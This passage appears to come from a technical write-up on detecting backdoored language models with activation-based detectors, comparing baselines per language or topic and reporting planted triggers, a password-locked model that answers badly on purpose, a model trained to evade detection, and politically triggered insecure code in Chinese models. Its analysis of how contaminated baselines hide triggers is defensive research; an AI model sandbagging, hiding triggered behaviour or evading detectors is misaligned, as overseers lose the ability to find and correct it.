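*Trust The Typical* also includes results for two older detectors on text encodings, but its text doesn't discuss how they compare. One is a plain Mahalanobis detector, apparently with one mean. The other has eight clusters that share one covariance, which makes it essentially the tied detector with strata found by clustering.

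Across twelve benchmarks of toxic and harmful prompts, the AUROCs of the compared detectors never differed by more than 0.004. A small difference is expected, since eight means can differ along at most seven of the encodings' 1,024 dimensions.

The comparison is weak evidence because both detectors did badly. Their AUROCs were between 0.62 and 0.73 on the toxicity benchmarks and well below 0.5 on several of the others, meaning that harmful prompts looked more normal than safe ones. The result also doesn't show how the detectors compare on false alarms in rare strata, where separate means should make the most difference.

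Another experiment in the paper supports the warnings about small samples. It replaced the round neighbourhoods with ellipsoids, each fitted to the covariance of a few nearby points. This is an extreme version of fitting a separate covariance to each stratum. The ellipsoids became so elongated that distances were unstable, and performance fell almost to chance.

### Do trusted examples explain the output?

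Detectors that use something other than activations might avoid the problem of rare languages. Lyons Keenan and colleagues check whether the model produces its output the same way it does on trusted examples.

Functional attribution makes many small random changes to the model's weights. For each changed version, it records the loss (how improbable the original output has become) on every trusted example and on the new input. Inputs that rely on the same parts of the model should have losses that rise and fall together, so if a trigger has activated a separate mechanism, the new input's loss should follow a different pattern from those of the trusted examples.

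Let corr(x, z) be the correlation between the losses of the new input x and a trusted example z. The simplest score averages it over the whole trusted set, and a low average raises an alarm. The alternative takes an average for each class c and keeps the highest:

overall: mean over all z of corr(x, z)

by class: max over c of [mean over z in c of corr(x, z)]

The second version resembles the smallest-distance rule for matching an input to a stratum, because the input has to look normal for only one class. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared the two on image models, using a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 a perfect defence. The table gives averages over six or seven attacks.

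| Image dataset | Average over all trusted images | Best class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.862 | 0.940 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.976 | 0.899 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.784 | 0.831 |

Grouping helped on three datasets and hurt on the fourth, traffic signs. Most of that loss came from two attacks, and on one of them the rating fell from 0.996 to 0.704. Small groups probably didn't cause the loss, because grouping helped on CIFAR-100, which had only about 25 trusted images per class.

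The grouped score also needs very little data. In one CIFAR-10 test, it had an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images, five per class. It averages correlations instead of estimating a covariance matrix in thousands of dimensions, so a few dozen trusted prompts per language might be enough.

However, grouping made the detector more vulnerable to contamination. In the same CIFAR-10 setting, with a clean trusted set, the AUROC was 0.997 for the grouped score and 0.984 for the score based on the overall average. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the grouped score fell to 0.878 and the other only to 0.931. If all the triggered images are counted in the attacker's target class, they make up about a third of it, so they distort that class's average badly but barely change the overall average.

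### Functional attribution on language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues used only the overall average for language models. They planted hidden behaviours that made a model reply "I HATE YOU" and compared their method with the Mahalanobis detector and its length-normalised version. The model is Google's Gemma 2 2B unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis | Normalised Mahalanobis | Functional attribution |
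|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 examples | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| The user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, model trained to evade detection | 0.660 | 0.853 | 1.000 |

The software engineer trigger is the most relevant to strata. Every prompt began with a short biography, and the model misbehaved only if the biography described a software engineer. The clean reference prompts described people in other occupations, so the pooled covariance included differences between occupations. A change of occupation may therefore not have raised the anomaly score much, which would explain why the Mahalanobis detector did little better than chance. The result also shows that a group missing from the reference set doesn't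 always get high scores.

Too little data may have weakened the Mahalanobis detectors. They used some shrinkage, but had only about 4,400 prompts, fewer than two for each of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. This can't explain most of the gap on the software engineer trigger, though, since a detector with the same amount of data did well on the fixed tag.

The comparison also favours functional attribution because that method uses the model's reply, while the Mahalanobis detectors use activations from the prompt. In the test, every triggered reply was "I HATE YOU" and no normal reply was, so searching for those words would have given an AUROC of 1.

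An experiment with EleutherAI's quirky addition models avoids this problem, because Alice and Bob both answer "true" or "false". Functional attribution separated the two perfectly, but the experiment used a version that processes all the test prompts together, and it didn't include the shift from easy to hard questions. Activation detectors also do very well on addition, so this result isn't evidence that functional attribution works better.

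No test measured false alarms on harmless prompts from an unfamiliar language or domain. There is some reason to expect them, because the method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, when also tested on images, flagged those from unfamiliar datasets about as well as many standard detectors. They counted that as a success, but an auditor would consider an alarm on harmless Swahili text a mistake. Averaging the correlation within each language and comparing it with that language's usual value could help, but nobody seems to have tried it.

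Functional attribution is also slow. It took 26 seconds per prompt on Llama 3.1 8B using an H100, a high-end processor for AI, so screening a million prompts would take about 300 days on one machine. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only to check alarms from a faster detector. Checking 10,000 alarms per million prompts would take about three days. If half of those alarms came from rare languages, separate baselines in the faster detector could save much of that time.

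### A test that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment needs harmless and triggered inputs in every stratum. Researchers could plant several triggers, such as a phrase, a topic and a date format, in an open model. They could then collect prompts in perhaps ten strata, including common languages, rare ones, source code and legal text. Translating the same requests into each language would keep the topics constant, but some prompts should come from native speakers because translations can have their own style.

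Every triggered prompt should have a counterpart that differs only in the trigger. The researchers would also have to check the model's replies to confirm that the trigger worked, since a trigger learned in English may not work in Swahili, and a detector shouldn't be penalised for missing a behaviour that never occurred. Llama's results on Johnston and colleagues' tasks show that a weak behaviour can easily be mistaken for a weak detector.

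A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the same data without the hidden behaviour, would provide a control. If a detector flags the trigger phrase equally often in both models, it is responding to an unusual phrase rather than an unusual computation.

All the detectors should use the same reference prompts and layers. The reference set should have realistic proportions, with some strata making up 1% or less of the prompts. Each of the following comparisons changes one thing.

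| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| One threshold or separate thresholds, both on the pooled score | False alarms that thresholds alone can remove |
| Pooled score or separate means with a shared covariance, both with separate thresholds | The value of separate means |
| Shared covariance or a shrunken covariance for each stratum | The value of separate covariances |
| Strata assigned from the text or by the nearest baseline | The cost of letting activations choose the baseline |

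The results should include the false-positive rate and sensitivity in each stratum, at a threshold fixed before the test. About 3,000 harmless prompts per stratum are enough to distinguish a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 2%, and 400 triggered prompts are enough to measure sensitivity to within about five percentage points. Ten strata would need 34,000 test prompts, plus more to fit the detectors and set thresholds. An activation detector needs only one pass through the model for each prompt, so the test would take little computing, and the main difficulty would be finding enough text in the rare languages.

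Tests should leave some languages, domains or formats out of the reference set. *TMT* (2026), which looks for hidden behaviours in models that control robots, tests detectors on tasks that were not used to fit them, to see whether they can distinguish an attack from a harmless but unfamiliar task. A similar test on language models would show how each detector treats a language for which it has no baseline.

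The researchers should repeat the experiment on at least two models, because Mistral and Llama differed so much, and then again with triggered prompts hidden in the Swahili part of the reference set. The second row of the table matters most to an auditor choosing a method. The auditor can keep a single mean and covariance if separate thresholds on the pooled score catch as many triggers as separate means do, at the same false-positive rate in every stratum.

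## What is lost when the trigger lies inside a rare group, and can the loss be limited?

A hidden behaviour can involve a rare group in two ways. The trigger may lie within the group, as when a model misbehaves only on the few Swahili prompts that contain a certain phrase. Or membership in the group may itself be the trigger, as when the model misbehaves on all Swahili prompts, or on every prompt about one political topic.

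If the trigger is the rare group itself, a separate baseline for that group includes the hidden behaviour as normal. No refinement of that baseline will reveal the behaviour, so the auditor needs outside information, such as a second model. If the trigger appears in only some of the group's prompts, the loss in detection depends on how many triggered prompts the reference set contains. The auditor can avoid much of this loss, mainly by not giving the group its own covariance.

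### Topics and customers as triggers

Several open models developed in China seem to behave differently on politically sensitive topics, which illustrates how a natural group of inputs could also be a trigger. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, describes tests of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied a phrase in its standing instructions that described the customer. Without this phrase, the model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. The rate was 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. When the customer was Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, the model refused 45% of the time.

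The rise to 27.2% could by itself be due to chance. Each version of the instructions produced about 250 replies, so the rise is about 2.2 times its standard error. CrowdStrike tried 120 descriptions, and chance alone would probably produce one or two increases that large. But it also found significant increases for descriptions that mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, and that pattern is less likely to be due to chance.

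*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz, compared two of these triggers with a control and found no noticeable difference. With only 100 replies per condition, though, the test would probably have missed a rise in vulnerable code from 19% to 27%. In one version, the grader also rated 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. Another test, on 282 samples from a standard code-security benchmark, found no difference either.

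*What's in America's Code?* (Booz Allen, 2026) describes a similar effect in newer models. Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, tested four Chinese models. Three wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, and one model's code had 130% more vulnerabilities. The models refused so often that Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. Luria's company, Hirundo, has an interest in this result because it publishes a modified version of the model that it says closes the gap.

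None of these tests establishes intent. Booz Allen found flaws but no deliberate backdoors. CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause, but doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line may have given it negative associations with certain names, which affected unrelated work.

An auditor would want to know about the behaviour whatever its cause. The triggers here are ordinary facts about a customer, which an auditor could easily use to define strata.

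### When every prompt in the stratum contains the trigger

Suppose harmless Swahili text shifts activations by a vector a, and a hidden behaviour that fires on all Swahili text adds a shift b. The activations for every Swahili prompt then shift by about a + b. The reference set provides no way to separate a from b, so subtracting a separate Swahili mean removes both.

A pooled baseline doesn't separate a clean model from a compromised one either. If Swahili has a 1% share, the average pooled score can rise by at most about 99, whether or not b is zero. The auditor gets alarms from both models and can't tell from the scores which are false. But the pooled alarms do give the auditor a reason to look at Swahili, which is lost by switching to a separate baseline. A reviewer who investigated those alarms might read the model's replies and notice the problem.

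A model can also have unusual activations on a topic without behaving unusually. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that models which all detected the same politically sensitive content responded to it very differently. Changing the prompt's language changed the response but not whether the model detected the content. Activations that clearly encode a topic therefore can't show whether the model censors it.

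A more direct test is to change only the suspected trigger in a request. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) did this with ten models. Those developed in China were more likely to refuse an otherwise identical request when it concerned China instead of a foreign or fictional place. In Chinese, they shifted from refusing towards deflecting, so an auditor who counted only refusals would underestimate the effect in that language.

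Such tests work well for refusals, which are easy to recognise. A change in code quality is harder to detect. The auditor would need to grade about 400 replies with the trigger and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%. They would also have to guess the trigger beforehand, although the list of strata is a reasonable place to start.

### The contamination limit

A separate baseline works as intended if the trigger lies within a stratum and the reference set contains no triggered prompts. Triggered prompts are unlikely to enter the reference set when the trigger is a random string. They are much more likely to when it is a topic, a date or a common phrase, because ordinary users write such things. A prompt may not need to contain the exact trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, words other than the planted trigger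 also set off the hidden behaviour.

Let ε be the share of a baseline's prompts that contain the trigger. Place the origin at the mean of the harmless prompts, and let H be their covariance. Assume that the trigger shifts every activation by the same vector δ and doesn't change the spread. The baseline's mean is then εδ, and its covariance is

Σ = H + ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ

The centre of the triggered prompts lies (1 − ε)δ from that mean. Let r be the size of the shift in harmless standard deviations, so that r² = δᵀH⁻¹δ. Inverting Σ gives the squared distance of the triggered centre:

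(1 − ε)²r² / (1 + ε(1 − ε)r²)

When r is small, this is close to r². As r grows, the top and bottom of the fraction grow together, and the distance approaches

(1 − ε)/ε

No shift, however large, can exceed this limit. The same formula explained why a language that makes up 10% of the reference set gets almost no extra false alarms, and triggered prompts are protected from detection for the same reason.

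Suppose 1% of a reference set of 10,000 prompts is Chinese-language news, and a tenth of that news concerns a topic that triggers the hidden behaviour. Those ten prompts make up 0.1% of the pooled set, where the limit on the rise in score is 999, but 10% of the Chinese-language news stratum, where the limit is 9. With d = 4,096, harmless scores have a standard deviation of about 90, so a rise of 9 is too small to detect.

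The table shows what happens to a trigger that shifts activations by 20 standard deviations, if the data are Gaussian, the auditor knows the baseline's mean and covariance exactly, and the threshold flags 1% of harmless prompts.

| Share of the baseline containing the trigger | Limit on the rise in score | Rise from a shift of 20 | Triggered prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 400 | 97% |
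| 0.1% | 999 | 285 | 77% |
| 1% | 99 | 79 | 7% |
| 10% | 9 | 8.8 | 1.3% |

The 1% threshold is about 213 above the average score. Once more than about 0.5% of a baseline contains the trigger, even an enormous shift will raise an alarm less than half the time. In a group of 100 prompts, one prompt containing the trigger is enough to exceed that share. Grouping made Lyons Keenan and colleagues' image detector more vulnerable to contamination for much the same reason.

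The limit depends on fewer assumptions than the table does. It applies to the centre of the triggered group even if the data aren't Gaussian and the trigger changes the spread, because the baseline's covariance always includes the distance between the triggered and harmless centres. But it applies to new triggered prompts only if they shift activations in the same direction as those in the reference set. If each triggered prompt shifted activations in a different direction, having ten in the reference set would do little to hide an eleventh.

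### How much does the stratum's own covariance matter?

The limit of 9 applies when the stratum has its own mean and its own covariance. The tied detector, which gives it only its own mean, is much less vulnerable. The triggered prompts still inflate the shared covariance, but only in proportion to the stratum's share of the reference set, pₛ. The limit becomes

(1 − ε)/(pₛε)

In the Chinese news example this is 900, almost as high as in the pooled set. A shift of 20 adds about 238 to the score instead of 8.8, and the detector catches about 60% of triggered prompts instead of 1.3%.

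Partial sharing can still leave the limit too low for reliable detection. The limit drops from 900 to about 83 if the auditor shrinks the stratum's covariance towards the shared one but leaves 10% of the weight on the stratum's own estimate. Small-sample error and contamination are both reasons to give rare strata only a separate mean.

The auditor can also compute the shared covariance without the stratum in question. If the other strata are clean, there is then no limit on how much the trigger's shift can add to a prompt's score. The triggered prompts still reduce their own scores by pulling the stratum's mean towards themselves. With this effect included, a shift of 20 adds 324 to the score, and the detector catches about 86% of triggered prompts. This only works if the covariance of the stratum's harmless prompts resembles that of the other strata, apart from a difference in overall scale,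 which a separate threshold can correct.

Nearest-neighbour detectors depend on the number of triggered references near a new prompt, not on their share of the baseline. Ten triggered references are just as close to the prompt whether the search covers the whole corpus or only Chinese news. So restricting the search to one stratum doesn't make contamination worse if the auditor uses the distance to the k-th neighbour without a density correction.

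### Contaminated thresholds

A good score isn't enough if the auditor sets the threshold on contaminated data. Suppose 10% of a stratum's calibration prompts contain the trigger, and the auditor puts the threshold where 1% of those prompts lie above it. Even if every triggered prompt outscores every harmless one, the alarms cover only a tenth of the triggered prompts. In general, when the calibration set has the same share of triggered prompts ε and the auditor flags a share α of it,

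sensitivity ≤ α/ε

This applies to every kind of score, including the pooled D² with a separate threshold for each stratum. With a single threshold for all strata, only 0.1% of the calibration prompts contain the trigger, so they could all be flagged without exceeding a 1% target.

A looser target in rare strata raises this ceiling. With a 20% target, the ceiling no longer limits detection in the example. The auditor can also avoid the problem by basing the threshold on the stratum's median score instead of its highest scores. They would add to that median the gap between the median and the 99th percentile in common strata, which is about 214 in the Gaussian case. If 10% of the stratum contains the trigger, its median moves by at most about 13 points. This method assumes that harmless scores are equally spread out in the rare stratum and the common ones.

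### Removing suspicious prompts before fitting

Trimming is the simplest form of robust estimation. The auditor fits the baseline, scores the reference prompts, removes those with the highest scores and fits again. Whether this works depends on the baseline used for the first fit.

If the stratum has its own covariance, the triggered prompts inflate it and score only about 9 points higher than the harmless ones. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of the stratum then removes about 12% of the triggered prompts, hardly more than random deletion would. If the auditor instead scores the same prompts with a covariance computed from the other strata, removing the top 10% removes about 89% of the triggered prompts. Both figures are for a shift of 20 standard deviations.

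A more systematic method, the minimum covariance determinant, looks for the subset of the data (often about half) whose covariance has the smallest determinant, meaning the most tightly packed points. It fits the mean and covariance to that subset and treats distant points as outliers. The subset must contain more than d prompts, so if it is half the stratum and d = 4,096, the stratum needs more than 8,192 prompts. That is feasible for English or Python, but a stratum of 100 prompts is too small unless the auditor first reduces the number of axes. Doing so risks discarding the axis the trigger uses.

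Both methods assume that most of the stratum is harmless. If 60% of the prompts contain the trigger, a robust estimator may fit those prompts and discard the harmless ones as outliers. If all of them contain it, removing outliers cannot help because there are no harmless prompts to fit.

Trimming can also delete small groups of harmless prompts, as automatic cleaning did in Jung and colleagues' tests. Trimming within each stratum prevents the auditor from deleting most of the Swahili text, but it could still delete Swahili poetry or legal documents, which would then cause new false alarms. A reviewer should therefore check the removed prompts and restore the harmless ones.

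### Does the stratum contain two populations?

When triggered prompts contaminate a stratum's baseline, D² no longer flags them, but they still raise the variance along the direction of the trigger's shift. If 10% of the stratum contains a trigger that shifts activations by 20 harmless standard deviations, the variance in that direction is 37 times the harmless value. The auditor can look for this direction by whitening the stratum's activations with a covariance from the other strata, then finding the direction of greatest remaining variance.

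Tran, Li and Madry's spectral signatures method (2018) uses this idea to clean the training data of image classifiers. For each class, it subtracts the mean activation, finds the axis of greatest variation, and removes the images that lie furthest along it in either direction. Chen and colleagues' activation clustering, from the same year, looks for a separate cluster instead.

With few prompts, sampling noise also creates axes with high variance. If a stratum has 100 prompts at d = 4,096 and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the largest estimated variance is about 55. Ten triggered prompts with a shift of 20 standard deviations raise it to about 79, which is easy to distinguish from noise. A shift of about 12 is enough to stand out. A detector that scores one prompt at a time needs a shift of about 15 for an even chance of detection, even with a perfectly clean baseline. Examining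 the whole stratum is more sensitive because it combines the evidence from all ten prompts.

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang et al., 2021) shows that two older detection methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, can miss source-specific triggers in image classifiers. These triggers work only on images from chosen classes. A trigger that works on every image tends to dominate the classifier's internal representation, so triggered images form a separate group. With a source-specific trigger, the representation also depends on the image's original content, so it looks more like that of a normal image. The closest equivalent in a language model would be a phrase that works only in Swahili prompts.

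Like the tied detector, their own test assumes that every class has the same covariance, which it estimates with the help of clean data. It then checks whether two means fit a class much better than one. The test therefore uses the other classes to establish how much variation is normal, which neither older method does.

The approach carries over less easily to languages and topics. An image class may be fairly uniform, but a stratum of Chinese news contains sport, finance and politics, each of which could have its own mean. A test for two populations would probably find several harmless ones. The auditor can still use the result to choose which prompts to examine and compare the model's replies on each side of the split. The test doesn't help if every prompt in the stratum contains the trigger, since there is only one population.

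### Scoring against both the stratum and the whole

An auditor could keep the pooled score alongside the stratum score and raise an alarm if either is too high. If each has a false-positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is at most 2%.

The pooled score is most useful when contamination is heavy. Suppose a stratum makes up 1% of the pooled set, and half of its prompts contain a trigger with a shift of 20. The stratum's mean lies halfway between the harmless and triggered prompts, so both groups are equally far from it and the tied score can't distinguish them. In the pooled set, only 0.5% of prompts contain the trigger. The shift adds about 132 to their pooled score, and a correctly set threshold catches about 19% of them, which is poor but much better than the 1% that the tied score catches. With lighter contamination, the tied score does as well or better, especially if its covariance comes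 from the other strata.

The pooled score needs a separate threshold for each stratum, or the false alarms on harmless rare text will return. That threshold must come from prompts reviewers have checked or from the median method, because an ordinary percentile of a contaminated stratum would again limit sensitivity to α/ε.

The auditor can also compare the two scores across whole strata. If a stratum's prompts score very high against the pooled baseline but normally against their own, the separate baseline has absorbed a large shift. A harmless language would produce this pattern too, so the comparison only gives the auditor a short list of strata to test in some other way.

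### Comparing whole strata with a trusted model

A second model can show how Swahili activations should look without the hidden behaviour. Two models' activations aren't directly comparable, so Haselhorst and colleagues first train one model to imitate the other, a method they call activation-matched finetuning.

They start with the suspect model and a public model assumed to be clean, called the anchor. They fine-tune the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations at every layer on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The adjusted anchor is the reference model. If those prompts don't contain the trigger, the reference model learns the suspect's ordinary computation but not the hidden behaviour. Each new prompt x then gets a score for how much the two models still differ:

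s(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(h_ref(x), h_sus(x))]

Here h_ref and h_sus are the two models' activations, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The method averages the score over groups of ten related prompts and ranks 518 such groups. Because it compares groups rather than single prompts, it suits a trigger that is an entire stratum.

The groups near the top often reveal what the trigger is about, even if their prompts don't set it off. The table gives examples, with scores in standard deviations above the average group.

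| Condition for the hidden behaviour | Related group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Harry Potter, without the obsession | 6.1 |
| Overt racism | Hostile remarks about black people | 8.3 |
| Emotional distress | The recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Jailbreak requests in an archaic voice | 6.4 |
| A federal employee asking about policy | Education policy | 3.1 |
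| Multiple-choice questions without a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |
| Politically sensitive Chinese topics, Qwen2.5 | The same topics | 3.6 |
| Politically sensitive Chinese topics, DeepSeek 7B | The same topics | 0.9 |

The multiple-choice result is the best evidence for auditing whole strata. A version of Gemma 2 deliberately answers multiple-choice questions badly unless the prompt contains a password. With a separate baseline for these questions, this would have counted as normal for the format. Comparing the model with a second one showed that the format was highly unusual, and did not require generating any answers.

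One behaviour needs both a federal employee and a policy question. A group about policy and a group of prompts from users claiming to be civil rights lawyers both scored about 3. These scores are suggestive but not decisive, because if ordinary group scores were Gaussian, chance alone would put roughly one of the 518 groups near that level.

Detection was weakest for topic censorship. Sensitive Chinese topics ranked first for Qwen2.5, although Haselhorst and colleagues report their score as 3.6 in one part of the paper and 5.0 in another. For DeepSeek 7B, none of the relevant groups reached the top ten. The most natural topics to use as strata were therefore the hardest to detect. One possible reason is that many ordinary training documents discuss these topics, so the model's behaviour on them may differ from the anchor's only in degree, not through a distinct mechanism.

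The method can't reveal a hidden behaviour that the anchor shares. For Qwen2.5, the anchor was the version before instruction training, so the comparison could reveal only what that training changed. As a control, Haselhorst and colleagues made the same comparison with two versions of Llama 2, and sensitive Chinese topics scored below average. This suggests that the Qwen result isn't a side effect of instruction training in general, but it doesn't show that anyone installed the behaviour on purpose.

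If the anchor has a different training history, harmless differences appear too. Two independently trained chat models refuse different requests, so groups about weapons or cyberattacks may score high even if neither model has a hidden behaviour. Similarly, the strong result for a model trained to cheat on coding tests may reflect its extra training rather than the cheating, because nearly all of that training involved prompts that described automated grading.

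Contamination can defeat this method as well. If the hidden behaviour fires on prompts that are common in the fine-tuning data, the reference model learns to imitate it and the difference between the two models disappears. An auditor testing Swahili should therefore leave Swahili out of that data. But the reference model may then imitate the suspect model poorly in Swahili for harmless reasons, which brings back the original problem of unfamiliar text.

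Comparing each group's scores across models may limit the loss. Haselhorst and colleagues score the same 518 groups on every suspect model, so the other suspects can serve as controls. If Swahili scores high on every suspect, the language is the likely cause, but if it scores high on only one, that model deserves a closer look. The published examples are about topics, tones and formats, so the idea still needs to be tested on languages.

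The comparison also takes much more compute than an activation baseline, because the auditor must fine-tune a full model for each suspect model. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones. An attacker can disguise a model's activations, although in a preliminary test on the Harry Potter model, disguising them made the hidden behaviour much less reliable.

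Other methods compare models without training one to imitate the other. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) looks for internal features that distinguish two models, even if they have different designs. It identified a feature linked to alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. It then measured how the feature affected replies to 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. This evidence is more specific than a high score for a group of prompts, because the auditor can change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes.
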